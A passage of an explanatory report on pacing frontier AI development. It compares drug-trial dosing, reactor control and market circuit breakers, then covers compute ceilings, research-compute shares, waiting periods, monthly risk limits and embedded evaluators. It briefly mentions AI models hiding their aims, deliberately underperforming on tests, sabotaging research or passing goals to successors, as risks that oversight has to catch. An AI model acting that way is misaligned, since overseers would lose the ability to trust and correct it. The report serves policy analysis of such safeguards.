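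This case closely resembles AI in one way, because bacteria and AI agents can both copy themselves after they escape. But biologists could test something near their worst case on mice, using a virus that does not harm people, and there is no comparable way to test an AI takeover of a society. NIH also had leverage over most of the relevant laboratories because it funded them, and few companies were then in the field.

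### Reactors and the neutrons that arrive late

People can control a nuclear reactor only because part of the process is slow. When a uranium atom splits, it releases two or three neutrons, and some of these split other atoms. The reactor's power stays constant if each generation of neutrons is as large as the last, and grows exponentially if each is slightly larger.

More than 99% of the neutrons come out almost instantly. In a typical water-cooled reactor, they cause the next round of splitting within about a ten-thousandth of a second. If all neutrons came out this quickly and each round produced 0.1% more of them than the last, power would grow about 22,000-fold in one second, much too fast for any operator or machine to correct.

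The other 0.65% are delayed neutrons. They come from fragments of split atoms that take a while to decay, about 13 seconds on average. As long as the surplus is smaller than 0.65%, the reaction can't grow on prompt neutrons alone and has to wait for the late ones. In a simplified model, the doubling time in seconds is then roughly:

doubling time = 0.69 × (0.0065 − surplus) / (0.08 × surplus)

If the surplus exceeds 0.65%, the reaction can grow without delayed neutrons, and the doubling time drops sharply. Engineers call this state prompt critical. The table gives the doubling time for several surpluses. Its last column shows how much power would grow in two seconds, roughly the time control rods take to fall into the core in an emergency. That column uses the same formula as the one for AI capability growth before a fix arrives.

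| Surplus per generation | Power doubles every | Growth in two seconds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 48 seconds | 1.03 times |
| 0.3% | 10 seconds | 1.15 times |
| 0.5% | 2.6 seconds | 1.7 times |
| 0.75% | 0.07 seconds | About 500 million times |

The last figure is theoretical, because heat would stop the reaction or destroy the core first. People can run the reactor described in the first three rows, but the fourth row describes an explosion, even though it differs from the third by only a quarter of a percentage point.

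Operators of nuclear reactors watch how fast power is rising as well as how high it is. A reactor at a millionth of full power is harmless at that moment, but if its power doubles ten times a second, it will reach full power in two seconds. During start-up, operators of American pressurised-water reactors typically keep growth below one order of magnitude a minute, a doubling every 18 seconds. Many reactors can shut down automatically if power rises too fast, even when it is still low. Near full power after refuelling, operators may raise power by only a few per cent an hour, because fuel pellets that swell too quickly can crack their metal casing.

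On 3 January 1961, three servicemen were working on SL-1, a small experimental US Army reactor in Idaho that was shut down at the time. To reconnect the central control rod to its motor, one of them had to lift the rod about 4 inches by hand, but he lifted it about 20 inches. The reactor became prompt critical, and within a few thousandths of a second its power reached about 20,000 megawatts, nearly 7,000 times what it was designed to produce. Water in the core flashed into steam, the reactor vessel jumped about nine feet, and all three men died. Investigators never established why he raised the rod so far, though the rods had been sticking.

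SL-1 was one of the smallest reactors in the country, so a cap on size would not have helped. A rule about average speed would not have helped either, since the reactor had been shut down for over a week. The limit on a single step failed because it existed only as an instruction. Designers of later reactors had to make sure that the core would stay shut down even with any one rod completely removed, which made this accident physically impossible.

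Amodei has proposed a waiting period during which a company may not use its new model to help build the next. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) quotes him calling it "a control rod that limits the speed of the AI automation loop". A control rod absorbs neutrons, which reduces the size of the next generation of neutrons. If operators insert enough rods, each generation is smaller than the last and the reaction dies out. A waiting period makes the next generation of models come later but doesn't reduce how much each model improves on its predecessor, so it is closer to a delayed neutron than to a control rod.

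Delayed neutrons keep a reactor safe only while the reaction can't grow on prompt neutrons alone. Gould and Bostock point out that research during a waiting period continues with the best model already in use, which is only slightly weaker than the one being held back. If that model is good enough to keep research accelerating, it plays the role of prompt neutrons, and the wait slows the acceleration without controlling it. Amodei's reactor comparison would fit better if the rule also limited how much research the older model could do.

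Reactors differ from AI in two more ways. In many reactors, the reaction slows automatically as the fuel heats up, because hotter fuel captures more neutrons without splitting. AI progress tends to speed itself up instead, because better AI makes research faster. Physicists had also measured the 0.65% precisely before anyone built a power station, while AI researchers have only rough estimates, such as Davidson's, of the point at which self-improvement would sustain itself.

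### When traders see the limit coming

On 19 October 1987, American share prices fell by more than a fifth. The following year, American exchanges adopted circuit breakers, which pause all trading when prices fall too fast. Under current rules, trading stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 index falls 7% below the previous day's close, and again at 13%. At 20%, the market closes for the day. The thresholds are reset each day, so they don't limit how far prices can fall over a month. Regulators use the pauses to give people time to read the news, check their systems and find money before they trade again, without taking a view on the right level of share prices.

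A five-second trading halt worked very well during the flash crash of 6 May 2010. Automated selling had driven down the price of a heavily traded futures contract so quickly that buyers nearly vanished, and the exchange's computers stopped trading in it. When trading resumed, the price steadied and began to recover. Five seconds was enough because the shortage of buyers was brief and computers did much of the trading. American regulators later introduced price limits for individual shares that move with the average price over the previous five minutes, so they limit how fast a price can change rather than its level.

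A limit can also change behaviour before anyone reaches it. *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) compares the predictions of a mathematical model of a market with a circuit breaker to actual trading. As prices approach the trigger, they swing more and trading surges, which makes a halt more likely. Economists call this the magnet effect. A trader who may soon be unable to sell has a reason to sell now, and each sale brings the halt closer. American markets halted four times in March 2020, and MIT Sloan quotes Hui Chen asking whether they had needed to halt so often during a major shock.

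China's stock market circuit breaker, an extreme example, came into force at the start of 2016. A 5% move in the CSI 300 index stopped trading for 15 minutes, and a 7% move closed the market for the day. On 4 January, the first trading day of the year, the index fell 5% in the early afternoon, then fell the other two points less than ten minutes after trading resumed. On 7 January, the index hit the first limit about 12 minutes after opening and the second about two minutes after the pause, so the trading day lasted less than half an hour, including the pause. The regulator suspended the rule that evening, after four trading days.

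The first pause had given investors 15 minutes to consider that they could be locked in if the market fell another two percentage points. In the US, the first and second limits are six points apart, and the second triggers only another pause. *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China* found that the halts failed to stabilise the market and increased volatility and speculation. *The magnet effect of circuit breakers and its interactions with price limits* (2020) found that, on one measure, the pull of individual share prices towards their own separate limits grew sixfold when the whole market came within 3% of its breaker. That result comes from a small group of shares in a collapsing market. Some of the fall would have happened without the breaker, and nobody can test how much. Still, the timing on both days makes it hard to argue that the rule calmed investors.

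Companies might also rush to train models before an AI speed limit stopped them, as nuclear powers rushed to test weapons before the 1958 moratorium. The temptation would be stronger if all companies shared one limit. Suppose a law stopped all large training runs once the frontier had advanced by a certain amount in a year. This would create a new race, because each company would want to go first in case a rival's model used up what was left. If each company had its own allowance, it would lose nothing by waiting.

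*Price Dynamics with Circuit Breakers* finds in a theoretical model that trading halts cause less of a rush when they depend on how violently prices are moving rather than on a particular price. An AI rule could likewise slow companies progressively as they approach a limit, so there would be no single threshold they would rush to beat.

Markets differ from AI in more basic ways. At worst, a halted market falls further when it reopens, and the exchange can stop every trade at once because all of them pass through its computers. Traders need the pause only to catch up with what is already happening, whereas AI researchers need the time to make discoveries.

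### Conditions for a working limit

The limits that worked have several conditions in common. Those that failed were usually missing at least one.

| Condition | Drug trials | Genetic engineering | Reactors | Stock markets | AI in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A quantity people can measure | Dose | Containment and volume | Neutrons | Price | Computing power; capability only roughly |
| A known delay before trouble shows | Usually hours or days | Short in mice, long in the wild | Seconds | Seconds to minutes | Not known for hidden faults |
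| Someone who can stop it all | Whoever runs the trial | NIH, for work it funded | Operator or automatic system | Exchange | Each company, for its own models |
| A first step too small to do much harm | One volunteer | Weakened bacteria | Very low power | None | Partly, in isolated tests |
| A way to move on | Rules for the next dose | Yes in America, often not in Europe | Written procedures | Fixed reopening time | Not agreed |

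AI development most resembles drug testing in how well its inputs can be measured. Inspectors can count the computation in a training run about as objectively as a pharmacist can weigh a dose. But the doctors who ran the TGN1412 drug trial in London knew the dose exactly and were still badly wrong about its effect. Limiting computation without testing capability at each step would repeat their mistake of relying on the input to predict the effect.

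The delay is a harder problem. OpenAI needed about three months to correct each of its two hacks in the summer of 2026, which is a usable first estimate for faults of the same kind. No such estimate exists for faults that a model hides, so nobody can say how long an interval would need to be. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares AI companies to a driver going 90 kilometres an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, who can hardly see an outstretched hand. He thinks that slowing to 50 would be no use and that the driver has to stop.

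He is right about 50 km/h, because a car at that speed needs nearly 30 metres to stop, but at a slow walking pace it needs less than one. A speed is safe if the driver can stop within the visible distance. Dose escalation in drug trials follows the same principle, since doctors choose the size of each increase and the wait before the next to suit what they can observe. The fog metaphor is therefore an argument against a limit that ignores how quickly people can notice trouble. But if the driver can't see the edge even when the car is on it, no speed above zero is safe, and that may be the situation with an AI that hides its aims until it has a chance to act on them.

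The exchange, the reactor operator and the trial doctor can each stop the entire process they control, but no one can stop all AI development. A company can halt its own training, and the US government has temporarily kept particular models out of service. Amodei has proposed letting the government block the deployment of models that independent testing finds too dangerous, but such a law would not bind developers in China.

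AI developers can start with small tests, but they have not reliably kept the effects small. A drug given to a trial volunteer can't spread to other people, but the Hugging Face attack began inside a test that was meant to be isolated. Developers would have to improve isolation before testing a new model could be as contained as giving a drug to one volunteer.

The last condition is the easiest to meet, because it requires no new science and no agreement with China. NIH could loosen its guidelines as evidence came in, and a stock exchange that halts trading has a set time to reopen, but the European rules on crops did not provide for cases where an assessment was favourable and nobody would act on it. A law on AI could state what evidence permits the next step, who judges that evidence, and what happens if they miss the deadline.

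## How could a speed limit on AI work?

A speed limit needs a quantity that someone can check and a rule about how fast it may grow. The main proposals would limit the computation used in a training run, the share of a company's chips used for research, which models may help with research, or the risk a company runs each month. Anthropic announced a small trial of one such rule on 30 November 2026. Apart from that trial, most estimates of what these rules would do come from simulations.

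### A yearly ceiling on training runs

Nardo's 2023 target limits the computation that goes into any one model. The ceiling starts at 10^24 operations on 1 January 2022 and rises by 0.2 orders of magnitude a year:

largest training run = 10^(24 + 0.2 × (year − 2022))

The target allows up to 6.3 × 10^24 operations in 2026, 10^25 in 2027 and 10^26 in 2032. This ceiling rises a hundredfold every decade, which would take four years at the 2023 growth rate. OpenAI used an estimated 2.8 × 10^25 operations to train GPT-4, so it would have had to delay the model's release from March 2023 to March 2029. Until then, the target would have worked as a level cap somewhere below GPT-4.

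Nardo deliberately set the starting date in the past. If the ceiling started from the size companies had reached when they signed, anyone who wanted a looser limit would have a reason to drag out the talks. One reader objected that companies without a model like GPT-4 would never agree to a deal that kept them second-class until 2029. Nardo replied that the non-proliferation regime let countries that already had nuclear weapons keep them. The reader answered that those countries could threaten anyone who refused to sign, but OpenAI could not.

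Nardo offered a target for others to rally around but left open who would enforce it. The simplest approach would be for inspectors to count the operations used in training, but a raw count misses improvements in algorithms. In 2023, the computation used in training runs was growing by 0.5 orders of magnitude a year, and by Davidson's figure, better algorithms added the equivalent of another 0.4. Effective compute, meaning computation adjusted for better algorithms, was therefore growing by 0.9 orders of magnitude, or about eightfold, a year. Limiting the growth of training runs to 0.2 orders of magnitude a year would still let effective compute grow by 0.6, or about fourfold, a year.

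Nardo anticipated this. His suggested measure, the effective training footprint, raises a model's count whenever a major discovery lets developers reach the same test score with less computation. It also includes the computation behind any earlier model that a developer built on, so splitting the training into stages doesn't lower the count. But counting all progress in methods would make the rule far stricter. If better algorithms added 0.4 orders of magnitude of progress a year, the raw computation in the largest training run would have to fall by 0.2 orders of magnitude, or 37%, every year. The limit would also depend on estimates of how much computation each discovery saves, which companies could dispute.

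A limit on computation might also slow the discovery of better methods, because researchers need chips to test their ideas. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) presents a simple model in which halving the growth of computing power, including the power used for experiments, also halves the growth of the time horizon. Under this model, if a developer's total computing power would otherwise grow by 0.5 orders of magnitude a year, limiting that growth to Nardo's 0.2 would lengthen a four-month doubling time for the time horizon to ten months. However, the model assumes that AI can't take over research and set off runaway progress on a fixed stock of chips, the outcome that supporters of a speed limit fear most.

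Many discoveries may also need too little computing power for a cap to prevent them. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) catalogued 36 pretraining improvements used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 and estimated the computation needed to develop each. Barnett concluded that caps on computation alone were unlikely to slow such progress dramatically. Caps might have more effect over time, because the computation needed for the most demanding improvements was doubling every year, faster than Nardo's ceiling would rise.

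A developer at the ceiling could also let its models think longer before answering, which adds nothing to the training count. One of Nardo's readers suggested adjusting the ceiling with a basket of benchmarks, much as economists use a basket of goods to measure inflation. But the reader soon noticed that this would give developers an incentive to move into fields the basket didn't cover.

### Shares of a company's computing power

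One kind of rule would limit the share of its computing power that a company can devote to research, but not the size of each training run. In August 2026, Lifland and colleagues proposed that frontier companies use at least 70% of their computing power to serve outside customers and at least 25% for safety research that they publish. At most 5% would remain for capabilities research. This would cost companies less than leaving chips idle, because they could keep earning money from their existing models.

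The requirement to publish means regulators don't have to judge whether research is for safety or capability. That would be hard, because much research improves both and the company knows far more about it than any regulator does. A company that passed off capability research as safety research would have to publish the results, so it would pay the whole cost and share the benefit with its competitors. But a company that has to publish everything will keep its best code out of its safety experiments, which makes them less useful. Lifland and colleagues therefore wanted to start with a share of about 5%, let auditors approve exceptions to publication, and raise the share to 25% once the arrangement worked.

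The customers' share also has a loophole. A company could have an outside firm use its model to generate training data and then buy that data. Lifland and colleagues would prevent this by forbidding frontier companies to buy AI-generated data or to train on their customers' data.

Someone also has to check the shares. Larsen and Dean worked out how, in four steps:

1. The company logs every job on its chips, including who started it, how long it ran and which model it used.
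2. It converts the hours on different chips into a common unit and sorts the jobs into capability research and everything else.
3. It publishes the totals, perhaps every two weeks, and describes a random sample of about 30 projects that it did not count as capability research.
4. An outside auditor checks the figures.

They conceded that a company determined to cheat could get around this basic version, but thought that further safeguards could limit the error to about 6%. An error of that size could still matter, because a company that reported using 15% of its computing power for capability research and hid another 6% would be doing 40% more of that research than it reported. Larsen and Dean worried most about chips left out of the accounts and research given the wrong label, partly because neither requires anyone to lie outright.

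#### How much would it slow research?

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, used a formula that gives a rough idea:

speed of software progress = labour^0.55 × research computing^0.45

Lifland and colleagues assumed that discoveries from safety research would help capabilities as much as another 5% of computing power, so the effective share for capability research would be 10%. In Larsen and Dean's illustration, a company starts at 64%. With the same amount of labour, a cut from 64% to 10% would slow progress to 43% of its original speed. But AI systems that do research run on chips that count towards the same share. If they did all the work and their number fell in proportion to the share, the speed would drop to 16%. The rule would therefore slow progress more as AI took over more of the research.

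METR guessed that AI itself accounted for about 80% of Anthropic's acceleration. Tadepalli argued from the formula that a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong reason to give them more chips, and that allowing for this brings AI's share below 50%. If so, limits on research computing would have more effect than METR's guess suggests.

Limiting research to a fixed share of a company's computing power slows growth only for a while. If the company's total computing power grows by a factor of 2.3 a year, the rate Epoch AI estimated for the world's stock of Nvidia chips, then after a little over two years 10% of the total will be as much as 64% was at the start. From then on, research computing grows as fast as it would have without the rule. To keep growth slow, a regulator has to keep lowering the share. Lifland and colleagues wanted the government to measure capabilities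 for this purpose, using an index, such as Epoch AI's, that included some secret tests. They thought auditors could give models extra training on the tested tasks to catch any that underperform on purpose.

*How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* (Calero, 2026) also favoured brakes that a government can adjust, such as a cap that rises over time at a rate the government can change, or a tax with a variable rate. Suppose a company uses 100 units of research computing that cost 1 each. If the tax is zero on the first 40 units, 50% on the next 30 and 200% on the last 30, those last 30 units cost 90 instead of 30. A company that could do without them would cut back, but one that thought they would win it the race would pay. A tax therefore lets companies decide which research is worth the price, but the government can't be sure how much research it will prevent. A cap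 fixes that amount, though its cost is uncertain.

#### Who should give up chips for safety research?

Safety research can get more chips from customers or from capability research. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) compares the two sources in an economic model of takeoff. Taking chips from customers doesn't change when new capabilities arrive, while taking them from capability research delays each one and so also gives safety researchers more time. The better source depends on how much customers would gain from reaching the end of takeoff. If they would gain a great deal, delay would deprive them of a lot, so the chips should come from their share.

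In Gan's baseline, taking chips from customers early on and using them for safety research reduces the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% in a lower-risk case. The best rule Gan tested that also cut capability research reduced the probability by at most one more percentage point. This counts against the plan by Lifland and colleagues, which gives customers more computing power. But Gan's regulator has to meet a deadline for every capability level, so the comparison covers only fairly short delays.

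### A wait before a new model joins the research

Amodei's November essay outlined legislation with five elements: risk assessments, outside testing and auditing, evaluators embedded in each company, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and broader pacing of frontier AI development. He paired these proposals with voluntary steps by Anthropic.

He pointed out that AI companies have long used AI to improve AI, for example by having it write code that filters training data. The other extreme would be models that build their own successors without anyone understanding how. He proposed separating the two with a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days, during which a significantly more capable model could not be used to improve later ones. A government agency could lengthen the period substantially.

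As an experiment, Anthropic adopted a 14-day wait before it uses a new model in capability research. The wait starts when training ends and applies to every new model that advances the frontier. Amodei said the company might lengthen the wait over time, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026).

#### Why 60 days buys about four months

Two teams estimated the effect with the AI Futures Project's model of AI development, which links AI abilities to effective compute. The model's main milestone is the Automated Coder, an AI so good at programming that the leading company would rather fire its human programmers than stop using AI to write code. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) explained that the model originally used METR's time horizons to predict when an Automated Coder would arrive. They now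 prefer to extrapolate how much AI speeds up programmers at AI companies, because nobody knows what time horizon an Automated Coder would have.

In this model, Gould and Bostock found that a 60-day wait delays superintelligence by 126 days and a 14-day wait delays it by 37. Lifland got similar results. A wait of 60 to 90 days delayed the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about three and a half to five. A 14-day wait delayed them by about two weeks and four weeks, respectively. These are medians of wide ranges. Lifland also generously assumed that the rule began in January 2027 and covered every small improvement to a model.

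The delays are short because researchers can go on using the previous model. The time lost to one waiting period is:

time lost = wait × (1 − 1 / speed-up from the new model)

If the new model would make research 20% faster, a 60-day wait sets research back ten days, because the old model does in 60 days what the new one would have done in 50. If the new model would double the speed, the wait sets research back 30 days. These delays add up across models, so the total can exceed 60 days and still fall well short of the extra year or two that Amodei wanted.

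#### Nine months instead of 60 days

In August, Lifland and colleagues had suggested a longer wait, under which researchers could use only models that had finished training at least nine months earlier to help with AI research. The table shows, for two rates of growth, how far ahead the newest model would be of the newest one researchers could use.

| Minimum age | Capability doubles every 4 months | Capability doubles every month |
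|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 1.1 times | 1.4 times |
| 60 days | 1.4 times | 3.9 times |
| 9 months | 4.8 times | 512 times |

The last figure could hardly occur in practice, because the rule would have slowed growth long before the gap became so large. The rule's main attraction is that it has little effect while progress is moderate and a very large one if progress takes off. Someone who doubts that AI will ever improve itself rapidly would therefore give up little by accepting it.

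It has two further advantages. A dangerous model would have to wait nine months before it could sabotage research or train its successor to share its aims. And the public would probably get each model before the company's own researchers used it, which would reverse the present order and give society more warning.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel wanted to guarantee this second effect. *Dwarkesh on public model release* (AdamYedidia, 2026) summarises his argument that the 60 days should begin only when a company releases the model to the public. Public release is risky, but letting a model build its successor is much riskier, so a company that doesn't trust a model enough to release it shouldn't let it build the next one. The drawback is that a company eager to start the 60 days might release a model too soon.

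A release calendar would go further by letting companies release frontier models only on fixed dates, such as twice a year. Customers and defenders would know when to expect new models, and no company could gain a few weeks by rushing. But a company that was nearly ready would be tempted to release a faulty model rather than wait six months for the next date. A calendar also wouldn't restrict how companies use their models internally.

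#### How to write the rule

Amodei's version doesn't specify what counts as a new model. Developers save copies of a model, called checkpoints, throughout its training, and can keep improving it in small steps. If the wait applied only to large gains, a company could avoid it by deploying each small gain separately.

annawang (2026), in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, drafted a rule with this problem in mind. The company sends an auditor a hash of each checkpoint, a short fingerprint that would change if anyone altered the model. For a set number of days afterwards, the company may use that checkpoint only for safety testing. The wait would start at 10 days and might rise to 90, because some faults of more capable models take longer to appear.

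The rule covers a family of models as soon as any checkpoint is substantially more capable than the last model to finish its wait, so small gains count once they add up. The company may keep training a checkpoint while it waits. annawang considered banning that too, but thought that developers would then submit fewer checkpoints for testing and that unused discoveries would pile up. In an emergency, the auditor could release a single checkpoint early, for example to counter a model that was already doing damage.

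The exemption for safety testing is one weak point. A researcher allowed to test a new model could ask it how to improve the next one, and nobody could make the researcher forget a good answer. Auditors would need to review what people and AI agents did with the model and decide whether it counted as capability research. A company could also do the forbidden work on chips that nobody monitors. For this reason, Lifland (2026) argued in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that even rules that aren't written in terms of computing power need audited accounts of it.

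### Limits in companies' own policies

Companies can adopt speed limits without waiting for a law. Anthropic came close in 2023, when its first Responsible Scaling Policy required new safety tests after every fourfold rise in effective compute, even in the middle of a training run. Effective compute was then growing about eightfold a year, so tests would have been due every eight months. If software progress became ten times faster, as Davidson thought possible, they would be due every seven weeks.

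The rule limited how far a model could advance between tests, but not how soon the next test could take place. If a company has to stop during the tests, their length limits its speed, but only loosely. With three-month tests, effective compute could still grow 256-fold in a year.

Davidson, writing for Forethought, proposed that AI companies put an explicit speed limit in their safety policies. For example, a company could promise never to make more progress in three months than it would in a year at its 2023 pace. Its own staff would see a breach long before outsiders did, because they have the internal test results and know how fast methods are improving. But the company could rewrite the promise when it became inconvenient, and outsiders couldn't tell whether it was keeping the promise unless it let auditors in.

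Anthropic has also postponed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its safeguards. BNN Bloomberg reported that the company will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress on safety and security by January. The postponement is therefore partly a safety gate, though Anthropic itself decides whether it has met the condition.

Lifland estimated that six weeks without pretraining would delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, although he thought the true figure was slightly higher. The delay is so short because research continues during those six weeks, and the training run can use the improved methods when it starts. The 14-day waiting period would cause a longer delay if Anthropic kept to it throughout takeoff, because it affects the research itself.

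### A limit on risk per month

Lifland and colleagues would ideally limit risk directly. Several independent organisations would each have the same access to a company as its employees do, and would estimate the chance that the company's work over a coming period will lead to an existential catastrophe. The government would take a weighted average of the estimates, with the same weights for every company, and require each company to keep its average below a limit, such as 1% a month.

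They reached 1% from an illustration. Suppose that at full speed it would take a year and a half to get from an Automated Coder to AI that beats top experts at virtually all mental work, and that this would carry a 75% risk of an irreversible AI takeover. They supposed that careful regulation could reduce the risk to about 40%. Three companies that each run a 1% risk every month for 18 months together run a risk of:

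1 − 0.99^(3 × 18) = 42%

However, a monthly limit allows more total risk the longer takeoff lasts. If regulation stretches the same takeoff to 30 months, the total risk rises to 60%, even though every company obeys the limit. To keep the total at 40% over 30 months, the monthly limit would have to be just under 0.6%. A rule like this therefore needs a limit on total risk as well, or a monthly limit that falls if takeoff lasts longer.

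Even a risk of 1% a month is very high by the standards of other industries. Lifland and colleagues compared it with American aviation rules, which limit the chance of a catastrophic failure to one in a billion per flight hour. The 1% monthly risk is about 14,000 times that limit per hour, and the accident would be far worse than a plane crash.

They still prefer this design because it rewards companies for making AI safer as well as for slowing down. Suppose a company could switch to a type of model that is ten times less efficient but reasons in text people can read. The switch might allow the company to continue under a limit on risk, but would only put it further behind under a limit on research computing. If a company caught a model trying to pass its own aims to the next one, a limit on risk would also give it a strong reason to withdraw that model and find out what went wrong, whereas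 a rule on computing shares would let it keep using the model more slowly.

The risk would be hard to estimate. An assessor can't check a figure like 1% a month against experience, since even at a true risk of 5% a month, a year would more likely than not pass without disaster. Companies would press assessors for low figures, and Westover expected that kind of pressure to defeat safety cases. A government could also use vague judgements to punish a company it disliked. A rule on computing shares would be harder to abuse in this way, because it applies to everyone equally and leaves less room for opinion. Lifland and colleagues also worried that monthly assessments would give companies little reason to invest in safety research that takes years to produce results.

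For these reasons, they think a government should introduce risk limits last. It could start with a simple temporary pause in which companies use all their computing power to serve customers. It would then introduce either minimum shares or the nine-month rule, and move to risk limits once there were competent assessors.

### Slowing early or late

Two rules can cause the same total delay but add the time at different stages. The table compares two such rules in Davidson's example of AI researchers running on a fixed number of chips, in the version where each doubling of efficiency needs 1.33 times as many papers as the last. The first rule limits research computing, which cuts the speed of research by just under a third. Under the second, researchers must wait two months before using each improved model.

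| Months for each doubling | No rule | Limit on research computing | Two-month wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 3.0 | 4.4 | 3.0 |
| Second | 2.0 | 2.9 | 3.0 |
| Third | 1.3 | 1.9 | 2.3 |
| Fourth | 0.9 | 1.3 | 1.8 |
| Fifth | 0.6 | 0.9 | 1.3 |
| Total | 7.8 | 11.4 | 11.4 |

Both rules add 3.6 months. The limit on computing lengthens every doubling by the same proportion, so it adds the most time to the early doublings, which take longest. The wait adds nothing to the first doubling but makes the last one take more than twice as long.

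Lifland and colleagues would rather have the extra time late, when they think mistakes are more dangerous and each extra month is worth more. This was one of their objections to fixed computing shares. A raw ceiling on training runs fits this preference even less well, since it has the least effect when AI improves its own software on existing chips. A limit on risk would in principle slow companies most when the danger was greatest, whenever that was.

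Starting early also has advantages. The AI Futures Project's forecasters put the median date for an Automated Coder between 2027 and 2030, and a government that plans to wait for that milestone may miss it. By the time everyone agrees that AI has passed it, AI may have reached more dangerous ones, and the government may have changed its mind. Rules already in force also give regulators practice and make stricter rules easier to introduce.

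Calero thought that nobody could time a pause accurately enough to catch the critical period. Pausing too early freezes progress when extra time is less useful, and stops people from learning when the critical period will come. An adjustable limit doesn't depend on choosing a single date in advance, although someone still has to notice when to tighten it.

In the forum post *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (elifland and romeo, 2026), Lifland and Dean compared limits on research computing with waiting periods. They judged the limits about as good or slightly better, but said they might well change their minds. Politics aside, they would combine the two, so that the limit on computing slows research at once and the waiting period takes over as AI does more of the work. The two policies would also share most of their inspectors, because both depend on knowing what a company's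 chips are doing. A government could have auditors start recording how chips are used before it had chosen a limit to enforce.

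## Can a speed limit hold when rivals are racing?

A company that slows down while its competitors don't may lose customers, staff and its place at the frontier. Governments have similar fears about other countries. Supporters of pacing therefore have to explain why anyone would keep to a speed limit, and how rivals would know that they were keeping to it.

### Two developers and one limit

Suppose two developers compete for a prize worth 100, and each can either keep to a speed limit or race. If both keep to it, there is a 10% chance of a disaster that leaves both with nothing, and otherwise each is equally likely to win. If both race, the chance of disaster is 50%. If only one races, the chance of disaster is 30%, and otherwise the racer has a 90% chance of winning. The table shows each developer's expected winnings.

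| | B keeps to the limit | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps to the limit** | A 45, B 45 | A 7, B 63 |
| **A races** | A 63, B 7 | A 25, B 25 |

A and B are in what economists call a prisoner's dilemma. Both would rather have 45 than 25, but each gains 18 by racing, whatever the other does, so both race.

The example assumes a company considers disaster no worse than losing the race. If it counted disaster as a loss of more than 90, it would do better to keep to the limit whatever its rival did. Companies that believe their own warnings therefore have less reason to cheat, unless they also believe the world is much safer if they win.

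Real developers also face the choice repeatedly. If each can see what the other did last quarter and responds to cheating by racing, a developer that cheats gains 18 once and then loses 20 in every later round. Lifland and colleagues thought that risk assessments that all the companies trusted could create a game of this kind and let them slow down gradually. They considered it very fragile, since a single defector could set everyone racing again. Retaliation also won't deter a developer that expects one round of cheating to give it an unbeatable lead.

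Cheating is less tempting under a rate limit than under a pause. Suppose capability doubles every year without a rule. A developer that ignored a pause for a year would be twice as capable as a rival that observed it. Under a limit of 0.2 orders of magnitude a year, the cheater would be only 26% ahead, because the rival would have advanced too. The honest developer would also have kept its research teams and training runs going, so it could speed up soon after it caught the other cheating. A government could respond to a rival's progress by loosening the limit a little, whereas under a pause it could only stay stopped or start again.

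Cheating on a speed limit is harder to catch than cheating on a pause. Suppose the limit is 7 points a year on the Epoch Capabilities Index and a company advances by 9. The margin of error on a recent score was about 3.25 points either way, so the excess would take more than a year and a half to exceed that margin. During a pause, a company advancing at the same pace would exceed it in four to five months. Inspectors enforcing a speed limit would therefore need access to more than test scores.

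### Inspectors inside the company

The first step in Amodei's September plan was to embed evaluators from an outside body, such as METR, in every frontier company. They would have lasting access much like an employee's. They would check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine both its finished models and how it trains them. Amodei considered this the key to verifying any promise about pacing. He cited banking, where government supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's own staff. By late November, Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators.

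Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, replied that supervisors are present in banks only because the government requires them and can impose huge fines. He also asked who would pay the evaluators. Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. Evaluators who earn a fifth as much as the Anthropic staff beside them will eventually apply for jobs there, while evaluators who earn the same will probably be paid by people with money invested in Anthropic. Karpf compared the arrangement to the accounting firm Arthur Andersen's relationship with Enron, the energy company whose fraudulent accounts it approved.

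METR's experience at Anthropic partly supports his view. The company withheld key evidence and dropped one planned check, but METR still published its conclusion that Anthropic had plausibly crossed its own early warning threshold. This suggests that evaluators without legal powers can publish findings that embarrass a company even though they can't force it to show them anything.

Legal powers don't guarantee that a speed limit will hold either. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, Federal Reserve supervisors had 31 unresolved warnings against it. They had seen many of the bank's problems but had not made it fix them in time. A law on AI would have to specify what evaluators should do when a company ignores them.

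Amodei agrees that the government should require embedded evaluators, and his November outline for legislation includes them. So far the White House has preferred voluntary commitments. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that on 29 September, President Trump and six AI companies signed an accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

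Companies may also fear that inspectors will pass their secrets to competitors. Lifland and colleagues suggested using AI auditors, because people can shut an AI down and erase its memory once it has reported. But someone would first have to establish that the auditing AI was reliable.

### Is it legal to agree on a speed?

American antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors. If two carmakers agreed to improve their engines more slowly, their customers would pay the same price for worse cars. An agreement between AI companies to limit how fast their models improve would look much the same to a court, even if its purpose was safety, so Amodei asked the government for a narrow waiver for certain conversations about safety.

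Six days after his essay, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI in a federal court in California. According to *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026), the complaint alleges an illegal agreement to slow the improvement of competing products. The plaintiffs want the court to forbid the conduct and award triple damages.

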